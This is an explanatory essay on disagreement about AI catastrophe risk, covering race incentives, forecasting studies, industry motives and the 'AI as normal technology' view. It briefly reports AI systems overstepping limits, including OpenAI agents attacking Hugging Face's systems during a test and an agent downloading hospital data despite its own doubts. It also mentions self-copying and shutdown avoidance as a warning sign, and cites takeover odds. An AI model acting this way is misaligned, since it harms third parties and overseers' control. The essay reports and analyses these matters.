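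Anthropic once accepted the burden of proof by pledging to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. It has since removed the pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A company bound by such a pledge may have to stop while its competitors continue, so it is hard to decide who should bear the burden of proof without also considering what competitors would do.

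### What would happen if one company stopped?

According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that researchers see the dangers clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, but he thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with superintelligence, and a careless one would have a 20% chance. A leader who is sure that somebody will build it compares 10% with 20% and tries to build it first. A researcher who thinks everyone could stop compares 10% with almost zero. They agree about how dangerous the technology is, but the leader concludes that the careful company should hurry, while the researcher concludes that it should stop.

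Quitting might also persuade the others to stop. If the probability of that is q, the risk after quitting is (1 − q) × 20%, which is lower than the 10% risk of staying only if q is more than one half. But if the careful company's care reduces the risk only from 20% to 18%, quitting is better whenever q is more than one tenth. The usual defence of staying in the race therefore assumes both that rivals would carry on and that the company is much safer than they are. Leaders tend to say more about the first assumption than the second. They also need to count the extra pressure their company puts on everyone else.

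The belief that rivals will carry on can be self-fulfilling, because each company can use the others as a reason to continue. That belief looked weaker by the autumn of 2026. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all agreed that AI development needs to slow down, Izaguirre reports. Such statements are easy to make, and they aren't evidence of what Chinese companies would do. But a leader can no longer assume, as Suleyman did in 2023, that American competitors have no interest in stopping together.

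The older cases support both sides. Every laboratory seems to have kept to the biologists' pause in 1974, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. The biologists could see what most of their colleagues were doing, while the two governments could see little of each other's work.

### What forecasters have found

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk could reach agreement by debating it. They published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All the worried participants were specialists in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

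The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics (median) | Worried participants (median) |
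|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by the evaluators now called METR that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning whether METR had found this would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

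The sceptics and the worried participants started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and no experiment planned for the next few years could show which one applies to AI.

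80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out how close the groups' forecasts were over a 1,000-year horizon. Part of their disagreement was evidently about when things would go wrong. But the long-range question also covered more outcomes, including a large fall in population or in well-being, so the longer horizon doesn't fully explain why the forecasts were closer. Some sceptics also thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One said that 1% and 25% chances of such a disaster should lead to the same policy.

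The study is good evidence of how informed people disagree, but poor evidence of how many experts hold each view. It had only 22 participants, and the worried ones were recruited through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published later in *Risk Analysis*, presents the work as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

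Larger surveys also find a wide spread of opinion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew these ideas, or perhaps people who don't find the danger plausible don't read about it.

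The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In its early results in 2025, the experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the institute's short summary of the fifth round, published in February 2026, left out much of the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people read a survey about when AI will beat superforecasters.

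Many of these forecasts now look too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions about AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually made sense to expect it in six to 18 months.

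Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecaster expected AI to solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, by 20 percentage points.

Some of the most worried forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected AI to progress faster than it did. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that actual progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and revised this to about 75% in July. They were still a good deal closer than people who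 thought little would change.

Todd's results should lower confidence in the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, especially because most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters. But the results don't show that AI will escape control, because someone can predict benchmark scores accurately without knowing whether a more capable model will obey people. The 2023 study suggests that even being wrong about the speed of progress might not change many people's minds about the danger.

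### Money, careers and selection

Company leaders have motives to believe they can control AI. They own shares in their companies, AI gives them power, and few people want to think their life's work might kill everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares when Coxon resigned.

Money doesn't fully explain these leaders' positions, though. Amodei and Altman said their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing, even though they needed investors and President Trump was calling such fears a "hoax" at the time. Both their companies have also delayed some training.

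Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that AI companies warning of danger seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. Others suspect that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful. Coxon denied that his own warning was a "marketing stunt", reports the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

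The companies reply that they mean what they say. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan is harder to explain as advertising than a frightening speech is, because it could put off future shareholders. Still, the delays have been short, and Amodei continues to oppose a full pause. Money probably influences which remedies leaders find reasonable more than whether they see a danger. If a company supported a law that kept it from training better models for several years, that would be much stronger evidence that its concern is sincere.

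Safety researchers have interests too, although usually with less money at stake. Some depend on donors who already worry about AI, and a researcher who decided that AI was easy to control would have less to study. Yampolskiy is famous for saying that control is impossible, so changing his mind would hurt his reputation. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which brought him influence, but he also gave up a career in the industry. These interests don't make the researchers' arguments wrong.

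The disagreement may come more from who chooses to work where than from dishonesty. If a company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom think AI will probably end in disaster, and half of those 20 resign, the share of pessimists falls from 20% to 11%, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new. The remaining researchers are more optimistic on average, and the company's critics gain ten well-informed recruits. AI safety research, in turn, mostly attracts people who already think AI is dangerous.

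Witnesses at the New York hearing came from both sides of this filter. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. Turner, who had left Google after it signed a Pentagon deal he opposed, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". The witnesses who still worked for AI companies gave no figure, and SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. The alarming testimony came from people who had quit and the reassuring testimony from people whose employers had sent them, so the council would have learned more from worried researchers who had stayed, such as Hubinger.

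But staff who stay may not feel free to speak. In October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few other details.

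The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

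Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled. A company that guards dangerous technology needs to enforce rules about secrets. But even if OpenAI acted fairly, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so the public could get a more optimistic picture than the staff have.

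### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject a premise that Suleyman and Yampolskiy largely share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control without a breakthrough in alignment or a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI capability, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to be similarly slow with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to respond.

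They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do only what people give it the access and resources to do. Engineers have many ways to restrict it, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and narrow permissions. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Yampolskiy would reply that a clever enough system could get more access than anyone intended.

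Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, a model asked to write a phishing email, which tricks people into revealing passwords, may not be able to tell it from an ordinary business message, because the model doesn't know what the sender plans to do. Email filters and secure logins protect people whichever model wrote the message.

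Scepticism about limits fits the history of encryption and the smuggling of AI chips. Resilience also helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But the incident counts against the idea that slow adoption will protect people, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use them. AI companies, whose research could produce superintelligence, have also adopted their own technology very quickly.

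Resilience also depends on society surviving the initial harm, so it suits fraud, hacking and many accidents but offers little against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly answer that such a disaster is too speculative to justify drastic policies, which again raises the question of who has the burden of proof.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker argument. He thinks an AI system powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agent that questioned whether downloading hospital data was ethical and then did it anyway. He also thinks people would have comparably powerful systems on their side, which is a fair argument for resilience.

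In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics who accused them of underrating AI. They said electricity and the internet were normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. They also argued that people confuse having access to AI with using it in depth. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using one on a given day.

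In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* wrote an article with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* to work out what the two camps had in common. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to accelerate its own research. They also agreed that AI much more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.
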